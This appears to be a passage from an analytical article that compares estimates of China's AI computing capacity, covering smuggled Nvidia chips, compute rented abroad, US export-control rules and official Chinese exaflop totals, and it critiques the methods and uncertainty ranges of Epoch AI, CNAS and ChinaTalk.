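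|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The last column is close to the full model, which has a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The full model draws the detection rate, the reporting accuracy and the size of each case at random, so its median need not match the simple version exactly. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which further work on the known cases would not remove.

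Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 80% for that rate in the main text, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used. Epoch AI often describes uncertain quantities with a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends of its range. That formula gives the footnote's median of 24.5% for 10% to 60%, but 28% for 10% to 80%.

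The model scales up the known cases, so it also multiplies any errors in them. At 25% detection and 80% accuracy, each extra 1,000 H100e in the cases adds 3,200 to the total. If the Supermicro servers held 97,000 H100e instead of 141,000, as server prices suggest, the simple estimate would fall from 612,000 to about 506,000.

A single detection rate for all cases is also questionable. It implies that for every discovered scheme the size of Supermicro's, undiscovered schemes moved about three times as much compute. But a scheme involving billions of dollars has more participants and leaves more records than a dealer with a few dozen chips, so it is presumably easier to detect. If investigators found 80% of the compute in large schemes but only 10% in small ones, the two large cases would imply about 161,000 H100e and the small ones 240,000, for a total of about 400,000. These rates are no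 better supported than Epoch AI's, but they show that the estimate depends on the size of the undiscovered schemes as well as their number.

### Counting resellers instead

Every smuggled chip also needs a buyer in China, so Epoch AI's other method estimates how many chips dealers there sell:

smuggled chips = number of resellers × chips per reseller ÷ share of chips sold through resellers

The ranges for 2024 come mostly from an earlier estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 resellers that year, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips go through resellers, and the rest go more directly to the companies that use them.

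A rough estimate for 2024 uses the median of each range. If both quantities are lognormally distributed, the medians are about 75 resellers and 1,600 chips per reseller, or 120,000 chips. Dividing by 82% gives 146,000. But a few resellers sell far more chips than the rest, so under the same assumption the mean is about 2,700 chips per reseller, which raises the estimate to 247,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the largest resellers, and Gate of the Era is the only one of that size for which Epoch AI cites a sales figure.

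For 2025 the inputs are even less certain. Fewer articles reported how many resellers there were, so Epoch AI widened that range to 20 to 200. It also allowed for larger dealers, with rates of up to 40,000 chips a year, in the months after the H20 restrictions.

Multiplying the number of sellers by sales per seller can count the same chip twice if one dealer buys from another. Sellers may also exaggerate, or claim to stock banned chips when they have none. On the other hand, reporters must have missed some sellers, especially those who deal only with customers they know.

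For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two results

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. It gives more weight to the estimate from known cases because those include specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the manufacturer's prices used earlier, the median number of chips would have cost at least $13 billion, about four times the gap in the Malaysian trade data.

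The median is higher than one might expect because both distributions have long upper tails. When an analyst averages draws from them, a very high draw raises the average much more than a very low draw can lower it. Without this effect, the median should fall below 615,000, the midpoint of 530,000 and 700,000, because the known cases get extra weight.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify because it assumes the two methods have unrelated errors that partly cancel out. Both methods use some of the same cases, and the Financial Times total may include some Supermicro servers. If Epoch AI had picked one method at random for each draw, the range would have stayed about as wide as the two original ranges. The agreement between the methods isn't strong confirmation either, since the top of the resellers' range is ten times the bottom.

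Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100 equivalents reached China. Its own interval gives a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and the chance is higher if one relies only on known cases. Good evidence supports a total of at least tens of thousands of chips, but the 300,000 figure depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

### Three estimates that share their inputs

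CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's comparison, which lists the CNAS median as 136,000 chips instead of the 140,000 that CNAS published.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
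| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | both years | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. If ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips had the same average performance as Epoch AI's, they would equal about 370,000 H100e, which would close roughly a third of the gap for that year.

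ChinaTalk got its total by adding 140,000 H100e for 2024 to 312,000 for 2025. In the 2024 figure, every smuggled chip counts as an H100 or H200, though CNAS thought about a third were the weaker A100s. ChinaTalk also added the ends of the two years' 90% ranges, 17,500 plus 176,000 for the lower end (193,500) and 780,000 plus 565,000 for the upper end (1,345,000). Adding the ends is correct only if the estimates for both years are always wrong in the same direction. If their errors are even partly independent, the range should be narrower.

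ChinaTalk's range for 2025 alone looks too narrow, however. Its top is about three times its bottom, while the top of CNAS's range for 2024 is about 46 times the bottom. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and the later evidence doesn't seem good enough to remove so much of the uncertainty.

The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk took its 2024 number from CNAS, and Epoch AI took both its range for chips per reseller and its number of resellers in 2024 from CNAS. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Aqib Zakaria, who made ChinaTalk's estimate, for their feedback. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical reseller sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

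The Supermicro case shows how much one document can change an estimate. After it became public, Zakaria raised the lower bound in his simulation, and ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

A new indictment does not always justify a higher estimate, because a model that allows for undetected smuggling already counts some of the chips that prosecutors later find. If a new case is about as large as the model predicted, the amount detected and the detection rate both rise, and the estimated total stays the same. The Supermicro case was probably larger than most people expected, so some increase was reasonable.

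Two more cases have appeared since Epoch AI made its estimate. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). US authorities have also arrested the owner of a California technology company, accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

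If each of these servers held eight Blackwells, the two cases would add about 17,000 H100e to the 282,000 already known. Dividing the 17,000 by a detection rate of 25% would raise Epoch AI's total by almost 70,000. But Epoch AI's total already allows for undetected smuggling, which includes any of these chips that reached China before the end of 2025, and any that arrived later fall outside the period it estimated.

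## Foreign compute that Chinese companies rent

Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips abroad. Their engineers send code and data over the internet to a data center in, say, Malaysia or the United States, and download the results, including any model they have trained there.

Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from training large models on rented chips abroad. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, so it hardly matters how far away the engineers are. Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk thinks signal delay probably rules out large training runs, but a reader who commented on its article disagreed and thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle to training.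 Serving users in China from Southeast Asia is also practical, since Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing and light in optical fibre covers the round trip in about 45 milliseconds.

### What the law allows

US rules require a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips stay outside China, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. ByteDance therefore can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but until November 2026 it could rent them there from another company. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

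The November 2026 rule restricts renting by controlling the supply of chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the US government's measure of computing power, and suppliers need a licence if they know a data center will exceed that. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s.

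Sites that work together as one system count as a single data center, so a cloud company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among them. A small Chinese developer could still rent a few hundred chips at an independent site. But replacing the roughly one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent would take about 1,350 such sites.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that social media companies use. ByteDance's apps, including TikTok, depend heavily on recommendations, so the company may be able to keep some of its rented chips without a licence. Restricting those chips to recommendations could be difficult, because they can also be used to train language models.

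The rule also seems not to cover chips inside the United States. Its licence requirement applies to exports and later transfers abroad, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its target as "overseas data centers". Wiley Rein notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it.

The 90-day grace period for existing data centers ends on February 17, 2027, and BIS will review licence applications case by case. The legal status of older contracts may be disputed. In May, the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were legal.

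### Why the records miss it

When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, only data crosses the Chinese border, so the chip doesn't appear in Chinese import records. Malaysian customs may have recorded the chip's arrival, but not who would use it.

Cloud companies' accounts show revenue by division and sometimes by region, but generally not how much comes from customers with a Chinese parent company. If ByteDance rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, the revenue may appear as Singaporean. As of May 22, King (2026) knew of no cloud provider that gives this figure to the public or the US government (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). BIS didn't say how much computing power was involved when it announced the November rule, according to *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (EconoTimes, 2026).

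Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual contracts reported in the press. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 37,500 H100e.

If the report had given only the $1.2 billion price, the number of chips would have been much less certain. At $3 an hour per chip, the Blackwell price used earlier for CoreWeave, $1.2 billion rents 15,000 chips for about three years. But much of the compute in Southeast Asia is reserved under contracts of five to seven years, and the same money would rent only 6,500 to 9,100 chips for that long.

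### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk starts from projects that reporters and researchers already know about. The most important is the cluster in Johor that it associates with ByteDance and Oracle, which is also the largest source of uncertainty. It then adds Tencent and Alibaba projects across Southeast Asia and facilities with confirmed chip counts, such as those used by INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, it relies on tender documents and other reports. Finally, it allows for rentals that nobody has discovered:

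rented compute = compute at known projects × multiplier for undiscovered rentals

Each project has a range of possible sizes, and the multiplier has a range of possible values. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The median is larger than each of ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips, but ChinaTalk considers it the least certain of the four estimates.

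The multiplier is the hardest part to justify. King counts about 670,000 H100e of reported rentals. Scaling that up to ChinaTalk's median takes a multiplier of about 1.5, which would be correct only if public reports covered about two-thirds of all rented compute. Epoch AI assumed that known smuggling cases cover only about a quarter of the total. If the same were true of rentals, the total would be about 2.7 million H100e, far above the top of ChinaTalk's range.

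Rentals are probably easier to discover than smuggling, since they were generally legal and the largest ones fill whole buildings. But smaller contracts with neoclouds can easily stay private. ChinaTalk says these contracts are the least understood part of the market, and it has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for compute. The top of its estimated range may therefore be too low.

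Some rented chips may also be counted in estimates of smuggling. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The 50,000 chips that Nvidia didn't find when it took inventory could be in China or in a Malaysian data center serving Chinese customers, so including them in both the smuggled and rented totals would count them twice.

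### Why the upper and lower bounds are so far apart

King calculates the most and the least that Chinese companies could be renting, rather than trying to estimate the number of undiscovered rentals. For the upper bound, King starts with Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips sold since 2022 and subtracts those that are unavailable to rent.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI compute sold from 2022 through 2025 | 20 million |
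| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove compute used by leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort out Epoch AI's "other" category of owners | 9 million |

The lower bound of 670,000 comes from reports of specific rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate.

The upper bound is 13 times the lower one because it includes every chip that King couldn't assign to another use, while the lower bound includes only chips that reports connect to a Chinese company. The difference is more than 8 million H100e, and cloud companies haven't said who uses them.

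Chinese companies are almost certainly not renting anything close to 9 million H100e, because that would leave nothing for the cloud companies' other customers. At the hourly prices used for CoreWeave, it would also cost roughly $95 billion a year if the chips were all Blackwells and $158 billion if they were all H100s. By comparison, Alibaba's entire AI investment plan averages about $18 billion a year. Renting ChinaTalk's median estimate would cost $11–18 billion a year, which is much easier to believe for several large companies together.

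The lower bound isn't a strict minimum either. King writes that China "is renting, or will be renting" compute in Malaysia, so some of the 670,000 H100e may not have been running yet. That could explain why ChinaTalk's range starts at 600,000, below the lower bound.

Another approach is to estimate how much compute Chinese companies need and subtract what they have at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates total demand at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the roughly 1.8 million that it counts inside China leaves about a million, which matches its estimate of rented compute. But a 20% error in the demand figure would change the remainder by more than half, and the article describes much of its method as guesswork.

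All of these figures predate the November rule. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold during 2026 and the leading developers' share stayed the same, King's upper bound would now be over 20 million H100e.

### Whether to count rented compute as China's

The strongest reason to include rented compute in China's total is that models trained on it can outlast the rental. If ByteDance trains a model in Johor and downloads it, the United States can later cut off access to the chips but can't take back the model. Leaving out a million H100e would seriously understate what Chinese developers can build this year.

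But the Chinese government can't rely on those chips as it can on chips inside China. The November rule lets the US government threaten foreign data centers with export restrictions if they keep serving Chinese customers without a licence. The Chinese government can't seize the chips, and when a contract ends the owner can rent them to an American company instead. Long contracts offer little protection if the host government or the chip supplier no longer allows the service.

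The host also knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and it can measure their power use. Nobody outside China has this information about a cluster in Ulanqab. The host may not know what the customer is training, or even who the customer is if an intermediary signed the contract. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

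Rented compute is best listed separately. An analyst who adds it to China's total instead should subtract it from the total of the country whose companies own the chips, to avoid counting them twice.

The effect of renting also depends on the estimate of China's domestic compute. King says that adding ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute would increase China's total by at least 80%, but the increase is 56% by ChinaTalk's own count of the chips in China. King must be using a lower figure for domestic compute, of less than 1.3 million H100e.

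### Proposals to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed "know your customer" rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Commerce Department still hadn't implemented them when ChinaTalk published its estimate in 2026.

Congress has concentrated on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would restrict rentals through licences rather than a ban. The Commerce Department could require a licence when, for example, a Chinese company wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center and the department considers this a risk to national security, as Senator McCormick's office (2025) explains. The bill could also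 apply to chips inside the United States, which the November rule doesn't seem to cover.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators to prioritise it. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In mid-November, ABC News reported only that it had passed the House.

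Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance systems, which are built on nearly twenty years of official guidance that renting out computing power isn't an export. This objection is weaker now that the November rule requires many of the same companies to change their systems anyway. By contrast, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends expanding the definition.

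Customer reporting also raises privacy concerns. ChinaTalk supports it, but wants lawmakers to limit the government's access to private data and protect cloud companies from excessive liability. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would instead let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Those reports may help investigators, but they would be a poor basis for estimating total rentals, because most rentals aren't misuse and a company that reports a customer may lose that customer's business.

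The November rule will probably produce more information than any of these proposals has so far. It requires data centers to check whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. American companies can also avoid the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries only if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These reports and the licence applications could give BIS a much better count of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Outside analysts may not benefit, because US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential.

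## China's total compute, and how uncertain it is

Chinese companies get AI compute from legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and renting abroad. ChinaTalk's estimates for these four sources add up to about 2.8 million H100e as of roughly the end of 2025. Analysts can check that total by estimating how much compute China's AI services and training runs need, or by converting the totals that Chinese government bodies publish into H100e.

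### Adding up the supply

| Source | Median H100e | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The estimate of smuggled compute has by far the widest range relative to its size. The range for rented compute is slightly wider in absolute terms, at 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of the total but account for about three-quarters of the width of its range.

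ChinaTalk seems to have calculated the range for the total by adding the low ends of the four ranges and then the high ends, which gives 1.75 million and 4.8 million. Like its two-year smuggling total, this assumes that the errors all go in the same direction, and there is little reason to expect that. A mistake about how many A100s China bought in 2021 is unrelated to a mistake about the size of a cluster in Johor. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, the smuggled total is too high and the rented total may be too low by the same amount, in which case the two errors would cancel out.

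If the four errors are unrelated, one can combine them roughly by taking the distance from each median to the end of its range:

distance for the total = √(legal² + smuggled² + domestic² + rented²)

That gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e. But some of the four ranges are probably too narrow. ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered rentals is small, and its range for smuggling in 2025 is much tighter than the evidence supports. These narrow ranges tend to offset the flaw in the method that produced the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so that range is still reasonable. ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude.

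Replacing one input at a time shows which disagreements matter most.

| Change to ChinaTalk's count | New total |
|---|---|
| Use Epoch AI's median for smuggling (660,000) | 3.05 million |
| Use only the rentals that King found in public reports (670,000) | 2.49 million |
| Rate Huawei's 910C at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers did | 2.74 million |
| Count each H20 as one H100 | 4.12 million |

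The last change has the largest effect, without changing the number of chips. It counts each of China's 1.5 million H20s as equal to an H100, which may be fairer for serving users. This adds 1.27 million to the total, more than the full width of any row's range. A unit designed for serving users would change the ratios for the other chips too, so 4.12 million isn't a proper estimate of China's capacity to serve users, though 2.8 million is probably too low.

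### Counting the work instead

In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino estimates how much compute China's AI workloads need, then scales that figure up to allow for chips that are idle or not yet installed.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users and businesses | demand, as chips running nonstop | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for serving | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
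| Chips needed | serving plus training, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% allows for quiet hours at night and for the spare capacity that companies keep for busy hours. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that a training cluster runs for four months of the year and is 80% busy during those months.

The largest item under serving is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino bases this on OpenAI's report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in a year, and about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. That is at least 290 trillion tokens. At his rate of 800,000 tokens per H100 per hour, processing them would take 41,000 H100s running all year. He then adds other American companies, largely by intuition, and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.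 His 50,000 therefore implies an American total of 125,000, about three times what the OpenAI report supports.

Other items rest on even less evidence. Corvino allows 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial AI, the number he is least confident in. His training estimate starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raises that by half because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute, and arrives at a national total equal to about 71 such runs a year. By contrast, he finds that about 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000 H100e, so even a large error in the number of casual users would hardly change his overall estimate.

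The final step affects the total far more than any of these. Corvino thinks that between 10% and 30% of China's chips are in use at any moment, with 20% as his central figure. The total falls to 1.9 million H100e at 30% and rises to 5.6 million at 10%. He writes that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000, but that is an average over the whole range. Moving from 20% to 21% lowers the total by about 130,000, while moving from 10% to 11% lowers it by about 500,000.

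Dividing by 20% also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 chips he divides by it aren't all busy, because he has already allowed for idle time in both serving and training. Average compute in use is 237,000 H100e for serving plus about 34,000 for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total.

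Perhaps he meant that China needs only 20% of its chips to handle the work, and the other 80% are surplus, in transit or waiting for installation. That is hard to believe, because Tencent blamed chip supply for its low capital spending and buyers paid smugglers up to twice the normal price. The 20% figure would make more sense if the workload count had missed a lot of work, which Corvino says is possible.

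The close agreement between ChinaTalk's two totals is weak support for either. Corvino, who made the workload estimate, and Aqib Zakaria, who made the supply count, didn't compare numbers until both had finished. But Corvino's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers nearly all of Zakaria's, so almost any supply total would have seemed to fit. If every rate of use between 10% and 30% were equally likely, the workload method would have about a one-in-five chance of landing within 10% of the supply count by luck. Corvino says both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

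His projections for 2026 raise another doubt about using a fixed 20%. He notes that AI use worldwide has grown about fivefold a year. If China's serving workload grew that much during 2026, his method would give about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, 8 million more than at the start. But the highest forecast for Huawei's entire 2026 output is 1.3 million. If the workload grew fivefold, Chinese companies must have started using idle chips or served far more text with each chip.

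### What the Chinese government publishes

Official Chinese totals measure "intelligent computing power" in exaflops (one exaflop is a thousand petaflops). The figure for the end of 2025 is 1,590. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, so there are two possible conversions:

if 16-bit: 1,590 exaflops ÷ 989 teraflops = 1.6 million H100s

if 8-bit: 1,590 exaflops ÷ 1,979 teraflops = 0.8 million H100s

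China's National Data Administration published its full report on digital development on June 8, 2026. According to Xinhua, the report gives the total as 1.59 million petaflops at FP16 (16-bit precision), so the larger conversion is the right one. The comment on ChinaTalk's article that cited the official figure had left out the precision. Using 16-bit figures for both sides gives nearly the same answer as the usual 8-bit H100e, because most AI chips run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

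Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. If Chinese officials used those higher ratings for Nvidia's chips, 1.6 million is too high.

Chinese reports also include a figure of 1,882 exaflops. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced it in April 2026 as the total for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). It isn't a revision of the 1,590 figure, which comes from a different agency and date.

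The table also includes three other totals from the ministry. *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (环球网, 2025) gives the total for June 2025. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) and *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) report the totals for June and September 2026, respectively, from press conferences. All the conversions assume 16-bit operations, but of the ministry's figures, only the one for June 2026 is labeled as 16-bit.

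| End of | Exaflops | Published by | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | industry ministry | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | industry ministry | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | industry ministry | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | industry ministry | 2.62 million |

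The two figures for June 2026 differ by about 10%. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, gave the higher one and said it was 50.9% above the end of 2025. That implies an end-2025 figure of 1,590, so his figure continues the National Data Administration's series rather than the ministry's. If the ministry's count was lower by the same proportion in December, it would have been about 1,450. Subtracting 1,590 from 1,882 therefore probably understates how much China added in early 2026.

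Older totals aren't comparable with newer ones. According to the Fujian government (2025), the ministry counted only 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. Its count of 788 exaflops six months later would mean almost ninefold growth. At 16-bit precision, 90 exaflops is about 91,000 H100s, but Nvidia had legally sold China chips equivalent to roughly 380,000 H100s by January 2025. The older series probably used 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly, or left out many data centers. 谷 reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 exaflops for 2024.

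### How well the official total fits

The official figure of 1.6 million H100s for the end of 2025 is best compared with ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, excluding rented ones. That count is 1.82 million H100e with smuggled chips and 1.37 million without them. The official figure is between the two, as one would expect if officials had counted some but not all of the smuggled chips. The official figure is better evidence than the workload count because government agencies can ask data center operators what they have.

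But the official statements don't list the facilities or the chips. The National Data Administration says a national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The industry ministry also has an automated monitoring system, and announced in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the totals come from these systems, they could rise simply because more data centers have connected.

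The growth in the ministry's figures suggests that something like this has happened. It reported a 146% increase in the year to September 2026, so the total a year earlier must have been about 1,054 exaflops. The increase equals almost 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in all of 2026, and the licensed H200s that Nvidia sold China by late October come to at most about 109,000. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and smugglers would have had to supply the rest, which is more than half a million. More likely, they supplied some of it, and better counting or the delayed installation of older purchases accounts for the remainder.

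### Reasons to overstate, and idle centers

Numerical goals for computing power give Chinese officials a reason to count generously, but the current national goal puts little pressure on anyone to inflate the figures now. That goal is 9,800 exaflops of intelligent computing by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). Reaching it from 2,592 exaflops requires growth of only about 37% a year, far slower than the growth the ministry has just reported. An earlier national plan, translated by the Georgetown University research center CSET, aimed for more than 300 exaflops of total computing power by 2025, 35% of it intelligent.

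Competition between provinces may put more pressure on them to report high figures than fixed targets do, because a province can stop once it meets a target but always gains in a ranking by reporting more than its rivals. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) advertises the province's second place in a national index, along with its 65.51 exaflops of intelligent computing.

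Guizhou, a southwestern province, published enough numbers for a rough test of whether its investment could have paid for the growth in computing power it reported. Its computing power nearly tripled in 2025 to more than 150 exaflops, over 90% of it intelligent computing, and investment in computing facilities exceeded 22 billion yuan, or $3.14 billion, according to China Daily (2026). The increase of nearly 100 exaflops equals about 100,000 H100s. The revenue and output estimates given earlier for Huawei work out to about $14,000 per H100e, so the chips would have cost about $1.4 billion. That is 45% of the investment, in line with the share estimated earlier for CoreWeave, so the investment could have covered the reported growth. The test is not strict, because the same officials published both numbers.

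Companies also have reasons to understate their compute. One with smuggled chips may prefer to leave them out of a government survey, even though selling them inside China is legal. And if Corvino is right that Chinese developers play down their compute while export controls are under debate, some data center owners may do the same.

Official totals include idle chips. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reported in November 2025 that use varies widely between AI computing centers, and that those led by local governments or state investment companies had the most room for improvement. The report gives no national rate of use. ChinaTalk's supply count also includes idle chips, so they don't explain any gap between the two totals, but both totals overstate how much computing gets done.

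Only one national percentage looks like a rate of use, and that is because it was mistranslated. The ministry reported that the *shangjialü* of China's computing facilities, the share of rack space that contains equipment, was 71.4% at the end of June 2026. Xinhua's English version, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), calls this a "utilization rate". But a full rack can hold idle chips, and the percentage also covers facilities that do ordinary computing. Using 71.4% instead of 20% in Corvino's calculation would give a national total of about 780,000 H100e, far below what China is known to have.

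Compute in small centers has limited uses, even when the centers are busy. The institute says that training a large base model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 advanced chips. It says a center with hundreds of petaflops, equal to a few hundred H100s, is enough for smaller models or for serving users. According to Xinhua, China had built 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more by the end of 2025, or at least 420,000 chips in total. The national platform could assign work to only 110,000 petaflops, about 7% of the total compute, so the government can't yet combine the rest into one large machine.

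### There is no official American total

No US agency publishes a count of the AI compute in the United States. Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's data for both countries when they compared American and Chinese computing capacity. The Chinese government is less open about individual companies and sites, but it publishes a national total every few months.

The National Data Administration says China's 1,590 exaflops rank second in the world. It must have compared that figure with someone's estimate for the United States, but Xinhua doesn't say whose in its summary. The ranking is hardly in doubt, since Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e.

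An official American total could be more useful than the Chinese one if it listed chip types and locations. Without an official total, any comparison relies on the earlier estimates of American compute, which come from company accounts and customs records.

### Why published shares range from 5% to 14%

Three estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ by almost a factor of three. Epoch AI put it at "just over 5%" in April 2026, and its later work with customs records gives about 10%. ChinaTalk says about an eighth, although 2.8 million out of its world total of 20 million is 14%.

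Most of the disagreement is about which chips to include. The table starts with the narrowest definition and adds one group at a time, using ChinaTalk's numbers throughout.

| Chips counted as China's | H100e | Share of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus smaller Chinese chipmakers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.0% |
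| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14.1% |

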